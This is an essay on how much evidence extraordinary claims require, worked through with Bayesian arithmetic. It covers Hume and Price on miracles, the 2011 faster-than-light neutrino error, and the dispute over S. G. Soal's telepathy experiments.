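People often estimate a prior by asking how frequently something happens among similar cases. The group of cases they choose is called the reference class, and the same event belongs to many reference classes. If an impact large enough to chill the climate happens on average once in a million years, the chance that one happened in the century when the Younger Dryas began is 1 in 10,000. If someone instead looks at sudden coolings and estimates that impacts cause 1 in 50 of them, the prior is 200 times as high.

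Both figures are invented, and neither is necessarily wrong. The 1 in 50 already takes the sudden cooling into account, while the 1 in 10,000 doesn't. Someone who starts from 1 in 10,000 should therefore count the cooling as evidence for an impact, but someone who starts from 1 in 50 should not, because that would count it twice. If their estimates are consistent and they calculate correctly, they will reach the same probability. The mistake is to combine the prior from one class with the evidence from another.

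Choosing between classes is harder with the levitation. The woman might say that she is an honest witness and that honest witnesses are right about what they saw at least nine times in ten. The sceptic might say that no levitation has been confirmed among the billions of people who have ever stood on a floor. Her class consists mostly of ordinary events such as handshakes, which honest witnesses report reliably, so its success rate is weak evidence about witnesses to levitations. A class of reported levitations would be more relevant, but to use it the two would need to know how many of those reports were true, and they disagree about that.

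According to Arbital, when two generalisations conflict, we should normally give priority to the deeper one, meaning the one nearer the start of the chain of causes. In its example, summers in the imaginary country of Freedonia have never averaged above 30°C. Carbon dioxide traps heat, so adding enough of it should eventually produce a hotter summer. The temperature record is evidence, but the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat helps to determine how hot the summers will be, so the prediction of a hotter one is not extraordinary. In the same way, the behaviour of bodies under gravity is a deeper generalisation than the reliability of witnesses. The advice wouldn't have helped much in 1800, when nobody knew enough about the space around the Earth to have a deep generalisation about stones in it.

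### A distant planet and an arsenic microbe

In 2025 astronomers reported possible biosignature gases, which may come from living things, on the planet K2-18b, and other researchers reanalysed the data. People who called the report extraordinary were often treating two claims as one. Truzzi distinguished an event from its explanation, and here the event is that the gases are present and the explanation is that something alive made them. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the gases are present, and a 10 per cent chance that life is their source if they are, the probability that life is producing gas on K2-18b is 5 per cent. A reanalysis that lowers the first figure lowers the result without giving any evidence about life. Experts can do a lot to estimate the first figure, which depends on instruments and known chemistry. For the second they have only one inhabited planet to go on, so their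 agreement that life elsewhere is plausible doesn't supply a prior for K2-18b.

The "arsenic life" paper, which Science published in 2010 and retracted in 2025, claimed that a bacterium could grow by using arsenic in place of phosphorus. By Deming's definition the claim wasn't extraordinary, because nobody had run a large number of identical experiments on that bacterium and seen them fail. Biologists who doubted it were relying on evidence from a wider class, since every organism they had studied needs phosphorus, which is part of DNA. The same reasoning leads biologists to assume that a newly discovered species uses DNA, and it was enough to make the claim's prior probability low before anybody repeated the experiment.

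## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

If an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior probability, Bayes' theorem turns Sagan's principle into a calculation. Suppose the woman and the sceptic agree, for the sake of argument, that the odds in favour of a levitation at that prayer meeting were 1 to 1,000,000 before anyone reported one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 would then bring them to even odds. A probability of 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, would require a ratio of 19 million, and 99 per cent would require 99 million.

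The probability of the evidence if the claim is true can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can reach a million only if the evidence had at most a one-in-a-million chance of turning up when the claim was false. Extraordinary evidence is therefore evidence that would be very improbable if the claim were false, and it need not be dramatic. Whether a man had risen from the floor or the woman had been fooled, she would have been shaken and would have talked about it for weeks, so her excitement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

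### Counting observations

Deming instead takes "extraordinary evidence" to mean an extraordinarily large number of observations. On this reading, if people have watched lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations of lead hanging in the air to establish that it can hang there.

If physicists filmed a hundred thousand pieces of lead hanging in the air, in separate trials with different equipment, nobody would go on saying that lead always falls. A million observed falls show that exceptions are rare, but they don't show that any particular well-recorded exception is a mistake.

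Laplace's rule of succession, which the philosopher of science John Earman discusses in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), gives a rough idea of how much a million observed falls of lead can prove. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of going one way, and that every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After n trials that all went the same way, the probability that the next r will do so too is (n + 1)/(n + r + 1). If a million pieces of lead have fallen, the chance that the next one will not fall is about 1 in a million, but the chance that the next million all will is only 1,000,001/2,000,001, or about one half. Physicists know much more about lead than a count of falls, so their prior for an exception is far lower. But if they had only the count, a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million would balance it, and a million and one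 pieces would not be needed.

### Price's lottery

Hume held that testimony loses force as the event it reports becomes more unusual. Richard Price, a nonconformist minister, attacked this view in *Four Dissertations* (1767). Price had also arranged the posthumous publication of his friend Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. According to Stigler's *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price almost certainly took up that work to find a defence against Hume on a question of theology.

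Price objected that people routinely accept enormously improbable things on slight testimony, and are right to. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that prints the correct winning number 99 per cent of the time reports that ticket 483,920 has won. The prior odds that this ticket won were 1 to 999,999. If it did win, the paper had a 99 per cent chance of printing its number. If another ticket won, the paper had a 1 per cent chance of printing a wrong number. Assuming each of the 999,999 wrong numbers was equally likely, the chance of printing 483,920 was 0.01/999,999, or about 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1. The report is 99 per cent likely to be true, and would be just as likely in a lottery with a billion tickets, because extra tickets raise the likelihood ratio by the same factor as they lower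 the prior odds.

Suppose the man who holds ticket 483,920 says, "Mine won." He would say so 99 per cent of the time if it had won, and 1 per cent if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is only 99, and the posterior odds are 99 to 999,999, or about 1 to 10,000. If all the ticket holders were like him, about 10,000 losers would claim the prize along with the one winner.

The man and the newspaper are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, but the man's lies always name his own ticket, while nearly all the newspaper's mistakes name some other ticket. A source's overall reliability therefore doesn't settle how strong its evidence is. For that we need the probability that the source would make this particular report if the report were false.

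Price's result fails if the paper is even slightly biased. Suppose ticket 483,920 belongs to the editor's nephew, and in one of every 10,000 mistakes the paper prints his number as a favour. The chance that it prints his number when he has lost rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million. The likelihood ratio falls to about a million, so the report is only about as likely to be true as false.

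Price confined his argument to witnesses with no motive to deceive. He claimed that an event reported by such a witness is as probable as the witness is reliable, however improbable it was beforehand. Earman shows that this is wrong. Laplace's urn holds 999 black balls and one white, so an honest witness who mistakes the colour of a black ball can only call it white, and all such errors support the same false report. Hume's principle therefore holds for the urn, although it fails for the lottery.

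Earman says that reports of miracles could resemble either, depending on the details. The woman's report of levitation is closer to the ticket holder's, because false reports from prayer meetings probably don't scatter over everything that might have happened there. Stories of holy people floating in the air are old and popular, so people who misremember or embellish are much more likely to arrive at one of these than at any particular ticket number.

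Hume wrote to Price that the criticism put the controversy in a light that was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". In the next edition of his essay, in 1768, he changed the claim that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly" amount to a probability to the weaker claim that none "has ever" done so. Earman thinks Price may have prompted the change, but finds the evidence unclear because Hume had already qualified the original claim in a footnote.

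Some defenders of miracles still use lottery examples. In *Belief in Miracles and the Presumed Requirement of Extraordinary Evidence*, Larmer (2024) imagines that his son, who never buys lottery tickets, phones to say he found one in the street and it won the jackpot. Larmer says it would be irrational to refuse to believe this without extraordinary evidence, and concludes that modest evidence is enough for an unusual event unless other evidence conflicts with it. But the son is claiming that his own ticket won, and the rarity of finding a jackpot in the street is itself conflicting evidence. If honest sons misread tickets or play jokes more often than they find jackpots in the street, the father should wait until somebody has checked the number.

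### How common strong evidence is

Mark Xu's blog post *Strong Evidence is Common* is a modern defence of Price's point that ordinary words can overcome enormous odds. Xu's example is telling somebody his name. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are, at a generous estimate, 1 to 1,000,000, yet after hearing the name most people would bet at 20 to 1 that it was on his driving licence. The two spoken words therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 24 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Xu accepts Sagan's principle but thinks that extraordinary evidence "might be more common than you think".

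Xu's statement of his name is strong evidence for the same reason as the newspaper's report. If one person in 20 gave a false name, picked at random from a million equally likely names, the chance that someone not called Mark Xu would say "Mark Xu" would be 1 in 20 million. A stranger who introduced himself as Napoleon Bonaparte would deserve less trust, because people who make up names choose that one far more often than one time in a million.

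The half-serious reply *Weak Evidence is Common* changes the question to "Are you evil?" The writer's "no" tells the listener almost nothing, because an evil person would say the same. The reply puts the likelihood ratio below 2, about one bit. Repeating a claim also adds much less evidence than making it the first time, since anyone who gives a false name to one guest at a party will probably give it to the next. Xu's examples show that people often get strong evidence about matters on which nobody has a reason to mislead them. The woman's case is different because she wants others to believe her claim and may be mistaken about it herself.

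The economist Robin Hanson thinks Sagan's principle applies when people too easily claim more than their evidence justifies. His fellow blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it applied whenever a claim had a very low prior probability. Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* explores the disagreement by modeling someone who warns of disasters, where large disasters are much rarer than small ones. The person gets an imprecise signal of how large the next disaster will be, gains both from attracting attention and from being right, and sometimes acts against their own interests. Listeners should discount the claimed size because the person exaggerates to get attention and because large disasters are rare. The second correction grows as the person becomes more erratic. But in the model, the total discount is the same for a moderate disaster as for an enormous one, so a claim isn't discounted more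 just because it is more improbable.

This result depends on the assumption in Hanson's model that errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one warning in 1,000 comes from a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, and that a blunder is equally likely to produce any of ten sizes of disaster. False warnings of the largest size would then make up 1 in 10,000 of all warnings. If disasters that large happen once in a million cases, a warning of one would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

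Hanson's *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?* accepts that extraordinary claims from erratic people are "more likely unusual noise than unusual truth", but holds that such claims from careful people are strong evidence. When a story passes along a chain of people, the noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In 1699 John Craig estimated how fast the evidence for the Gospels was fading with each retelling. He used this to calculate a date for the Second Coming, assuming that Christ would return before the evidence vanished. Hume replied that the later links in the chain were only printers and copyists, who make few serious mistakes.

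UFO reports are a harder test of Hanson's approach. Hanson counts more than 100,000 sightings since 1940 and guesses that at least 1,000 of them are both well supported and dramatic. He thinks mistakes can explain only a modest fraction of these, and he gives substantial weight to amazing devices that belong to secret groups on Earth or elsewhere. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, objects that Hanson offers no argument for ruling out mistakes, the usual explanation for sightings of ghosts and Bigfoot. A thousand cases are 1 per cent of the total, so if one mistaken report in 100 contains enough confused detail to look inexplicable, we would expect about 1,000 such cases without any amazing devices. Hanson would need to estimate how often that happens, and the rate could easily be as high as 1 in 100.

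### How error and deceit limit the evidence

Scientists usually report how improbable their result would be if it were due to luck. Suppose a telepathy experiment gives a result that luck would produce one time in a billion. If luck were the only alternative to telepathy, the likelihood ratio would be as high as a billion. But, as in the earlier card experiment, a fault could also produce the result. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault would do so, for instance because the subject could see the cards reflected in a window, the ratio is only about 1,000. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000,000, the posterior odds are 1 to 1,000.

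Running more trials doesn't help, because the subject can go on looking at the window. Even if the chance of getting the result by luck falls to one in a trillion, the likelihood ratio will still be about 1,000. To raise it, the experimenters have to make the fault less likely, by covering the window or having somebody else repeat the experiment. The same limit applies to fraud. The British mathematician S. G. Soal reported telepathy results with astronomical odds against luck, but those odds had no bearing on whether he was honest.

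Three laboratories can provide much stronger evidence than one. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would produce the result, and the faults are independent, the chance that all three have such a fault is one in a billion. The combined likelihood ratio is a billion, enough to turn odds of 1 to 1,000,000 into 1,000 to 1. But all three might use the same brand of card-shuffling machine, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a defect that would produce the result in every laboratory. The combined ratio then can't exceed 10,000, and the posterior odds can't exceed 1 to 100. A fourth laboratory would add a lot of evidence if it shuffled by hand, but almost none if it used the same machine.

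A single witness can be mistaken, lie or do both, and Earman works through each possibility for the urn. Suppose a witness misperceives the colour one time in ten and, independently, lies one time in ten. This witness will call a black ball white 18 per cent of the time, either by mistaking it for white and reporting honestly or by seeing it correctly and lying. (A witness who mistakes the colour and then lies tells the truth by accident.) The likelihood ratio for a report of "white" is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, compared with 9 for a witness with only one of the two failings.

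Hume quoted a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", the statesman famous for his honesty. Earman distinguishes two things this could mean. One is that for every witness who sometimes errs or lies, there is a story too improbable to believe on that witness's word alone. This is correct when errors work as they do with the urn. The other is that some story is too improbable for any witness to make credible. This doesn't follow from the first, because a sufficiently reliable witness could overcome any prior above zero. Larmer quotes the nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman, who held that a miracle needs no special kind of testimony, only that of "competent and honest men". The arithmetic supports Newman on the kind of testimony, but competent and honest people make mistakes at some rate, and that rate limits what their word can establish.

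### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 a team of physicists called OPERA reported that neutrinos, nearly weightless particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had gone about 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds, or billionths of a second, earlier than light would have. The team had measured about 16,000 neutrinos over three years, and the chance of getting such a result by luck was roughly one in a billion.

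Physicists had strong reasons to doubt OPERA's report that neutrinos travelled faster than light. Relativity had passed a century of tests, and neutrinos from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987 had reached the Earth within hours of its light after a journey of about 160,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not exact, but it helped keep the prior odds of the claim very low.

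The OPERA team asked other physicists to help find an error. Some suspected that the long pulses of particles from CERN had distorted the timing, so in November the team repeated the measurement with very short pulses. It detected 20 neutrinos, which again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This made the long pulses a much less likely cause, but the team had used the same timing equipment, so the test could not rule out a fault there.

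Early in 2012 the team found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal was not properly connected. This had made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 nanoseconds too early, while a clock running slightly fast had hidden about 15 nanoseconds of the error. Together the two faults accounted for the whole effect. ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory with its own timing equipment, had caught seven neutrinos from the November pulses and found that they travelled at the speed of light. By June, ICARUS, OPERA and two other detectors had all measured new pulses and got the same result.

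A physicist who in 2011 put the odds of faster-than-light neutrinos at 1 to 1,000,000, and the chance of an undiscovered fault of this size at 1 in 1,000, should have raised the odds to about 1 to 1,000 on hearing the report. That justified looking for the fault and repeating the measurement, but not giving up relativity. The case also counts against Deming's way of measuring evidence. The 16,000 neutrinos were 16,000 observations, but because they all depended on the same cable, they were weaker evidence than seven neutrinos that didn't.

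### Independent witnesses

Many witnesses together can overcome a limit that no single witness could. In 1699 an anonymous writer in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society proposed that if each of N witnesses gives an event a probability of a, together they give it 1 − (1 − a)^N. By this formula, 20 witnesses who each make a story 10 per cent probable make it 88 per cent probable. The formula leaves out how probable the story was beforehand. If the story had started at 50 per cent, a witness whose word lowered it to 10 per cent would be evidence against it, and 20 such witnesses should lower it further.

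The English mathematician Charles Babbage gave a sounder argument against Hume in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (second edition, 1838). Babbage argued that if independent witnesses tell the truth more often than not, enough of them would make a miracle credible, however improbable it is. For example, witnesses who are right 99 per cent of the time each have a likelihood ratio of 99. Three of them multiply the odds by about 970,000, which brings odds of 1 to 1,000,000 almost to even, and a fourth raises the probability to about 99 per cent. Witnesses who are right only 51 per cent of the time each have a ratio of 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, so it takes 346 of them to bring the same odds to even.

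Earman points out that witnesses needn't be right more often than not, as long as they are more likely to report an event when it happens than when it doesn't. If each witness reports a levitation 90 per cent of the time when one occurs and 60 per cent of the time when none does, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 35 independent reports would raise odds of one in a million to better than even. If witnesses were equally likely to report a levitation either way, no number of reports would change the odds.

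All this requires the witnesses to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the event happened, one witness's testimony tells us nothing more about what another will say. Millions of Americans believe that aliens have abducted them, but Earman is not persuaded. He rejects a prior of zero, and says he would still not believe if hundreds of millions of people made the claim, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. His main reason is that the witnesses aren't independent. Their similar drawings of their captors suggest that they have seen the same television programmes.

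Because of the collective excitement at faith-healing meetings, Earman also doubts that people there meet even the weak condition of being more likely to report a cure when there is one than when there isn't. He calls this a personal opinion that only research on crowds and on particular cases could support. The woman might bring forty worshippers who all say they saw the man rise. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a dim light and somebody shouting "He's rising!" would lead all of them to say so when he hadn't risen, their combined testimony has a likelihood ratio of at most 100. The same testimony from forty strangers watching through separate windows, each unaware of the others, would be much harder to explain away.

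Independence also helps explain two of Hume's examples. He said that if writers in all languages agreed that the whole Earth had been dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers everywhere found the same tradition, philosophers should accept it as certain. But if Queen Elizabeth's physicians, court and Parliament all declared that she had died, been buried for a month and then returned to rule for three years, he would not believe it and would sooner put the story down to "the knavery and folly of men". The English court could have conspired to stage a false death, but writers in every country could hardly have conspired to invent the darkness. This doesn't justify rejecting the Queen's return regardless of the evidence, because if enough hostile foreign ambassadors had examined the body, a conspiracy would become improbable too.

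### What Hume's maxim compares

Hume summed up the first half of his essay in the maxim that no testimony establishes a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". Readers agree that he was comparing two improbabilities but disagree about which two, and on some readings the maxim is false.

The philosopher David Owen discussed the dispute between Hume and Price in 1987. The simplest case is a witness who can only say yes or no, and who is right with probability t whatever has happened. If p is the prior probability of the miracle, the testimony makes it more probable than not when:

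p × t > (1 − p) × (1 − t)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − p − t + pt, and subtracting pt from both sides leaves p > 1 − t. So the miracle must have been more probable beforehand than a mistake by the witness. This is very close to Hume's wording, and it is correct when the witness chooses between yes and no. But it fails for the newspaper, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time and reports an event with a probability of one in a million, because the maxim would reject a report that is 99 per cent credible. According to Earman, Price understood the maxim in much this way, and so thought his example refuted it.

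Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel offered a better reading in 1991, in which the prior probability of the miracle must be greater than the prior probability that no miracle happens and somebody reports one anyway. The newspaper's report passes because the probability of a false report is about one in 100 million, far less than the one in a million for the event itself. The ticket holder's claim fails because his chance of losing and still claiming the prize is about 1 per cent. Earman objects that a report can pass this test and still be probably false. Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in a million, people would report it only one time in 1,000 if it happened, and the chance of a false report is one in 100 million. The report passes, but the probability of a true report is only one in a billion, so a false one is ten times as probable.

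In 1996 Sobel replaced the first figure with the probability that the miracle happens and somebody reports it, which gives the right answer in every case. Earman prefers to take the testimony as given and compare the probability that the miracle happened with the probability that it didn't. Under both versions, testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not. Earman concludes that Hume's maxim is a tautology. George Campbell, a Scottish minister who answered Hume in 1762, had already called it "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant".

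Although Hume's maxim is a tautology, it is still useful because it directs sceptics to how often people falsely report events of this kind, rather than to the witness's general honesty. That rate of false reports is what distinguishes the ticket holder from the newspaper. But Earman is right that the maxim doesn't show that false reports of miracles always outnumber true ones. Hume needed evidence about actual cases to show that, and Earman finds his survey of them cursory. The charge that Hume simply assumed the answer is separate.

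Hume added that even when the testimony outweighs the evidence against it, we must subtract the weight of that opposing evidence. Earman calls this double counting. When the newspaper's report has brought the odds to 99 to 1, that figure already includes the long odds against that ticket, so subtracting them again would be a mistake.

Hume still has defenders. Peter Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's book an "abusive and merciless attack". William Vanderburgh argues that Earman misunderstood Hume, whose idea of evidential probability has a different structure from the mathematical theory. If so, Earman can't fault Hume for stating a tautology in that theory. But Hume's defenders must then explain how to weigh testimony against experience without the theory. Hume spoke of subtracting one from the other, and Earman objects that he never defined the procedure. The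 newspaper and the ticket holder show why it needs a definition. Both are wrong 1 per cent of the time and both report an event with odds of about a million to one against it, yet only one deserves belief.

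## Science against telepathy: the dispute of 1955 and its outcome

In the 1940s and 1950s many people thought S. G. Soal's experiments were the best evidence for telepathy yet produced. Soal taught mathematics at Queen Mary College in London, and the odds against getting his results by luck were enormous. In 1955 an American, George Price, argued in the journal *Science* that telepathy conflicts with established science and that fraud was therefore the better explanation. In 1978 Betty Markwick, who had studied the surviving records, published strong evidence that Soal had cheated. Price's appeal to science gave the right answer about Soal, but that doesn't settle whether it was a good argument.

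### Soal's card-guessing experiments

Soal began as a critic of such work. In 1934 J. B. Rhine of Duke University reported that some people could guess the symbols on hidden cards more often than luck would allow, an ability he called extrasensory perception, or ESP. Soal ran his own card-guessing tests, found no evidence of ESP in more than 120,000 guesses, and openly scorned Rhine's claims. According to Scott's *S.G. Soal* (1988), a colleague then urged him to compare each guess with the cards just before and after the intended one. Scored this way, two of his subjects, Basil Shackleton and Gloria Stewart, had done far better than chance.

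Anyone who tries enough ways of scoring the same guesses will eventually find one that looks impressive. The statistician Diaconis (1978) uses Soal's rescoring to illustrate that it is often unclear which outcomes should count as ESP. He says that a second experiment can sometimes deal with the problem, and Soal did run new experiments.

Between 1941 and 1943 he and K. M. Goldney held 40 sittings with Shackleton. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, an entry by Donald West of the Society for Psychical Research, describes the procedure. Soal prepared a list of random digits from 1 to 5. An experimenter sat opposite the agent, the person whose thoughts Shackleton was supposed to read, with a screen between them, and showed her one digit at a time through a hole. The agent had shuffled five animal pictures and set them in a row, so only she knew their order, and the digit indicated which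 picture was the target. Shackleton sat in the next room with the door open and wrote down an animal. The experimenter called out when to guess but didn't know which animal the digit stood for, so the voice couldn't reveal it. After each session the experimenters posted a handwritten copy of the score sheets to C. D. Broad, the head of the philosophy department at Cambridge.

Shackleton's guesses tended to match the next picture in the sequence. When the experimenters doubled the pace, his guesses matched the picture two ahead. When the agent only touched the backs of the cards, without knowing which was which, he scored no better than chance. In some experiments, somebody chose each digit at the last moment by drawing a counter blindly from a bag, so nobody could have known the next picture when Shackleton guessed it. His success there seemed to require precognition, meaning knowledge of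 the future that doesn't come from inference. Broad discussed the results in a 1944 paper, "The Experimental Establishment of Telepathic Precognition".

Soal then tested Stewart over five years. He replaced Goldney with a former student, Frederick Bateman, saying he preferred "an atmosphere free from suspicion".

### Why Stewart's scores support trickery as well as telepathy

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed the Stewart series in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). In his figures, Stewart made 37,100 guesses. With five cards to choose from, she would be expected to get about 7,420 right by chance. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that total, is √(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 77. Stewart had 9,410 hits, nearly 26 standard deviations more than expected. Yet she was right only 25.4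 per cent of the time instead of 20, or about one extra hit in every 19 guesses.

To compare telepathy with luck, let n be the number of guesses, f the fraction that were right and p the fraction that luck predicts. If telepathy gave Stewart exactly the success rate f, the likelihood ratio of telepathy against luck is given by:

ln(likelihood ratio) = n × [f × ln(f/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))]

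Here ln is the natural logarithm. The bracket comes to about 0.00846, and multiplying it by 37,100 gives about 314, so the likelihood ratio is about 10¹³⁶. This slightly overstates the case for telepathy, because the strength of the effect was chosen to fit the scores. If all success rates from 20 to 100 per cent were equally likely under telepathy, the ratio would be about 140 times smaller, which makes no practical difference. Jaynes says that ESP researchers who compare only these two explanations will regard telepathy as virtually certain.

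But readers of Soal's report can think of other explanations. Someone may have kept poor records, Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the experimenters may have left out her bad days or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes, and assumes that deception could produce the reported scores about as easily as real telepathy.

Suppose a reader begins by giving telepathy a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the figure Jaynes chose for himself, and deception 1 in 1,000. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to luck. Once the reader sees the scores, luck is no longer credible. Deception and telepathy explain the scores equally well, so both become about 1,000 times more probable. Deception rises to almost 1 and telepathy to about 1 in 10 million. Deception is still 10 million times as probable as telepathy, and more hits of the same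 kind could not change that.

A reader who began with a prior probability of 1 in 100 for telepathy and 1 in 1,000 for deception would end up believing in telepathy at odds of 10 to 1. The calculation therefore can't show which of the two readers is right. A believer will ask why Jaynes judged every form of deception more probable than telepathy. The obvious reason to give telepathy such low prior odds is established science.

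Jaynes admits that people who reason this way will sometimes disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. This happened to him when he and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, found a method of estimating frequencies in signals that was orders of magnitude more precise than the usual one. Other scientists did not believe them at first, though they would have believed a claim of a 50 per cent improvement. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

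### George Price's argument and Broad's principles

George Price, a research associate in medicine at the University of Minnesota, took Hume's side, unlike Richard Price, who had answered Hume with a lottery. He had believed in ESP until he read Hume on miracles. The parapsychologist Robert Thouless summarises George Price's reasoning in a passage on survivalafterdeath.info. Price thought that error could not explain the best ESP experiments, and that the odds against luck were overwhelming. He also held that an improbable explanation is always better than an impossible one. Fraud was only improbable, so he looked for ways Soal could have cheated and described several.

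Price's conclusion went far beyond Soal's work. According to Time's *Challenge to Psi*, he attributed ESP findings in general to clerical and statistical errors and unintentional sensory clues, and attributed any findings these could not explain to "deliberate fraud or mildly abnormal mental conditions".

Broad gave the best-known account of what telepathy conflicts with. In a 1949 article he described what he called basic limiting principles, which people take for granted in daily life and in science. One is that an effect can't come before its cause. Others are that we can learn another person's thoughts only from what that person says or does, or from other perceptible signs, and that we can perceive a distant thing only if it affects our senses. Center for Inquiry (1978) gives a similar list and says that a mass of observations supports these principles, so we should keep them unless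 the evidence makes it more reasonable to reject them.

Broad, however, thought that Soal's results were genuine and that the principles therefore had exceptions. He and Price agreed that the principles and the results could not both be right, but Price rejected the results instead. The conflict alone was no reason to reject one rather than the other, so Price needed to show that the evidence for the principles was stronger than the evidence that Soal was honest and careful.

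### Meehl and Scriven's reply

In January 1956 *Science* printed several replies, including one by the psychologist Paul Meehl and Michael Scriven, the philosopher who later called atheism obligatory when there is no evidence for God. Both had commented on a draft of Price's article. In *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, Meehl and Scriven (1956) said that his argument needed two hypotheses, that ESP is incompatible with modern science and that modern science is complete and correct. If ESP is compatible with science, a sceptic can't cite science against it. A sceptic also has no right to accuse experimenters of fraud merely for reporting something that would change science, if science may be incomplete or wrong. They rejected both hypotheses and said that Price had defended only the first.

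Paul Meehl and Michael Scriven compared Price with someone who called the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley liars. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light waves, and found none. The evidence for the accepted theory was stronger than the evidence for their honesty, so by Price's reasoning they must have cheated.

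This is a good objection to calling telepathy impossible. But a sceptic who says only that telepathy is very improbable doesn't need science to be complete and correct. If the probability that Broad's principles hold without exception is 999,999 in a million, and telepathy would break them, then the probability of telepathy is at most one in a million, however much scientists have still to learn about other things. The journal's editorial on the dispute, *Extrasensory Perception* (D.W., 1956), similarly held that a conflict with accepted science makes the claims for ESP highly improbable but not necessarily false, and that new evidence could make them probable.

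Price had given eight specific reasons for thinking ESP incompatible with science. Meehl and Scriven rejected seven of them.

| Price's charge | Meehl and Scriven's answer |
|---|---|
| Distance doesn't weaken ESP. | Nobody knows how faint a signal can be and still work, so distance may weaken it enormously. |
| Shielding doesn't affect it. | The experiments show only that shields against electromagnetic radiation don't work, and detectors find no such radiation passing between the two people anyway. |
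| Subjects read dye patterns in the dark. | Chemical analysis can identify a dye without light, and so can study of the impression it leaves. |
| Subjects read a card in the middle of a pack without interference from the others. | This counts against a simple radiation theory. So does the Pauli principle, by which no two electrons in an atom share the same state, and physicists accept that. |
| The body has no organ for ESP. | The same is true of many known functions, and the neurophysiologist J. C. Eccles denied the charge. |
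| Subjects don't learn, and tend to lose the ability. | They knew of no experiment that rewarded or corrected subjects after each guess and still found no learning. Adults don't improve their reflexes with practice either. |
| Different investigators get very different results. | The investigators tested different people in different circumstances. Stenographers' speeds would vary in the same way. |
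| Subjects know the future. | Physicists' current kinds of explanation can't account for this. |

The seven answers support Meehl and Scriven's statement that Price could not name a law of physics that telepathy breaks. But several of them rely on something that nobody had found, such as a signal that ordinary shields don't stop or an organ that receives it. This is enough to answer the charge that telepathy is impossible, but it does much less against the charge that telepathy is improbable, because the probabilities of these assumptions multiply. If the signal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, and people have a 1 in 100 chance of being able to detect it if it exists, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000.

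Meehl and Scriven replied that precognition was not a phenomenon in physics, and that people had already accepted the equally disturbing idea that the Earth rotates. The comparison with the Earth's rotation shows that a shocking idea can be true, which Price needn't deny. The claim about physics is weak, because when Shackleton wrote down the picture that a counter drawn later would select, the draw and the movement of his pencil were both physical events, and the later one seemed to have affected the earlier. Meehl and Scriven therefore could not answer the charge that mattered most for Shackleton's results.

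Price's test for telling a new phenomenon from magic was to try to imagine a detailed mechanistic explanation of it. Meehl and Scriven had a better objection to this test, which was that scientists need to be able to establish a fact before anyone has explained it. They added that the test would have excluded Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the whole of electricity and magnetism.

### Where Price and Rhine agreed

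Price (1956), in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?*, said his argument rested on the claims that earlier demonstrations of ESP had not convinced most scientists and that parapsychologists could perform an experiment that would. He denied that it rested on the two hypotheses. He had proposed such an experiment himself, to be performed before a mostly hostile committee, and pointed out that neither Rhine nor Soal had called the test unfair, though both rejected it.

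If Price's case rested only on that, it supported a weaker conclusion than his article had drawn. The lack of a convincing experiment justifies saying that ESP is not proved, but the claim that successful experimenters cheated needs its own evidence, as Truzzi later insisted of all critics who make such claims. Rhine (1956), in *Comments on "Science and the Supernatural"*, noticed that Price had also been inconsistent in declaring ESP so completely impossible that fraud must explain the results, then asking for an experiment to persuade him that it was real.

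Rhine also asked why Price had not looked for tangible evidence against even one parapsychologist. Price answered that it would be hard to prove in 1955 that one person had whispered something to another in 1945. He did have some circumstantial grounds for doubt. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner had suggested that Soal use simple recording devices while Stewart was still producing good results, and Soal had refused. Price also quoted Soal's remark that the sort of marvels Americans reported were, in England, "quickly exposed as frauds or conjuring tricks".

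The physicist Percy Bridgman said he would rather believe that something was wrong with his understanding of probability than believe in ESP. Price replied that Soal had alternated between runs in which the agent knew the order of the cards and runs in which she didn't. The results matched standard probability theory when she didn't know the order, but a flaw in the theory would have affected both kinds of run. This is a good argument against Bridgman, but it doesn't rule out cheating, because a cheat could have chosen which runs succeeded.

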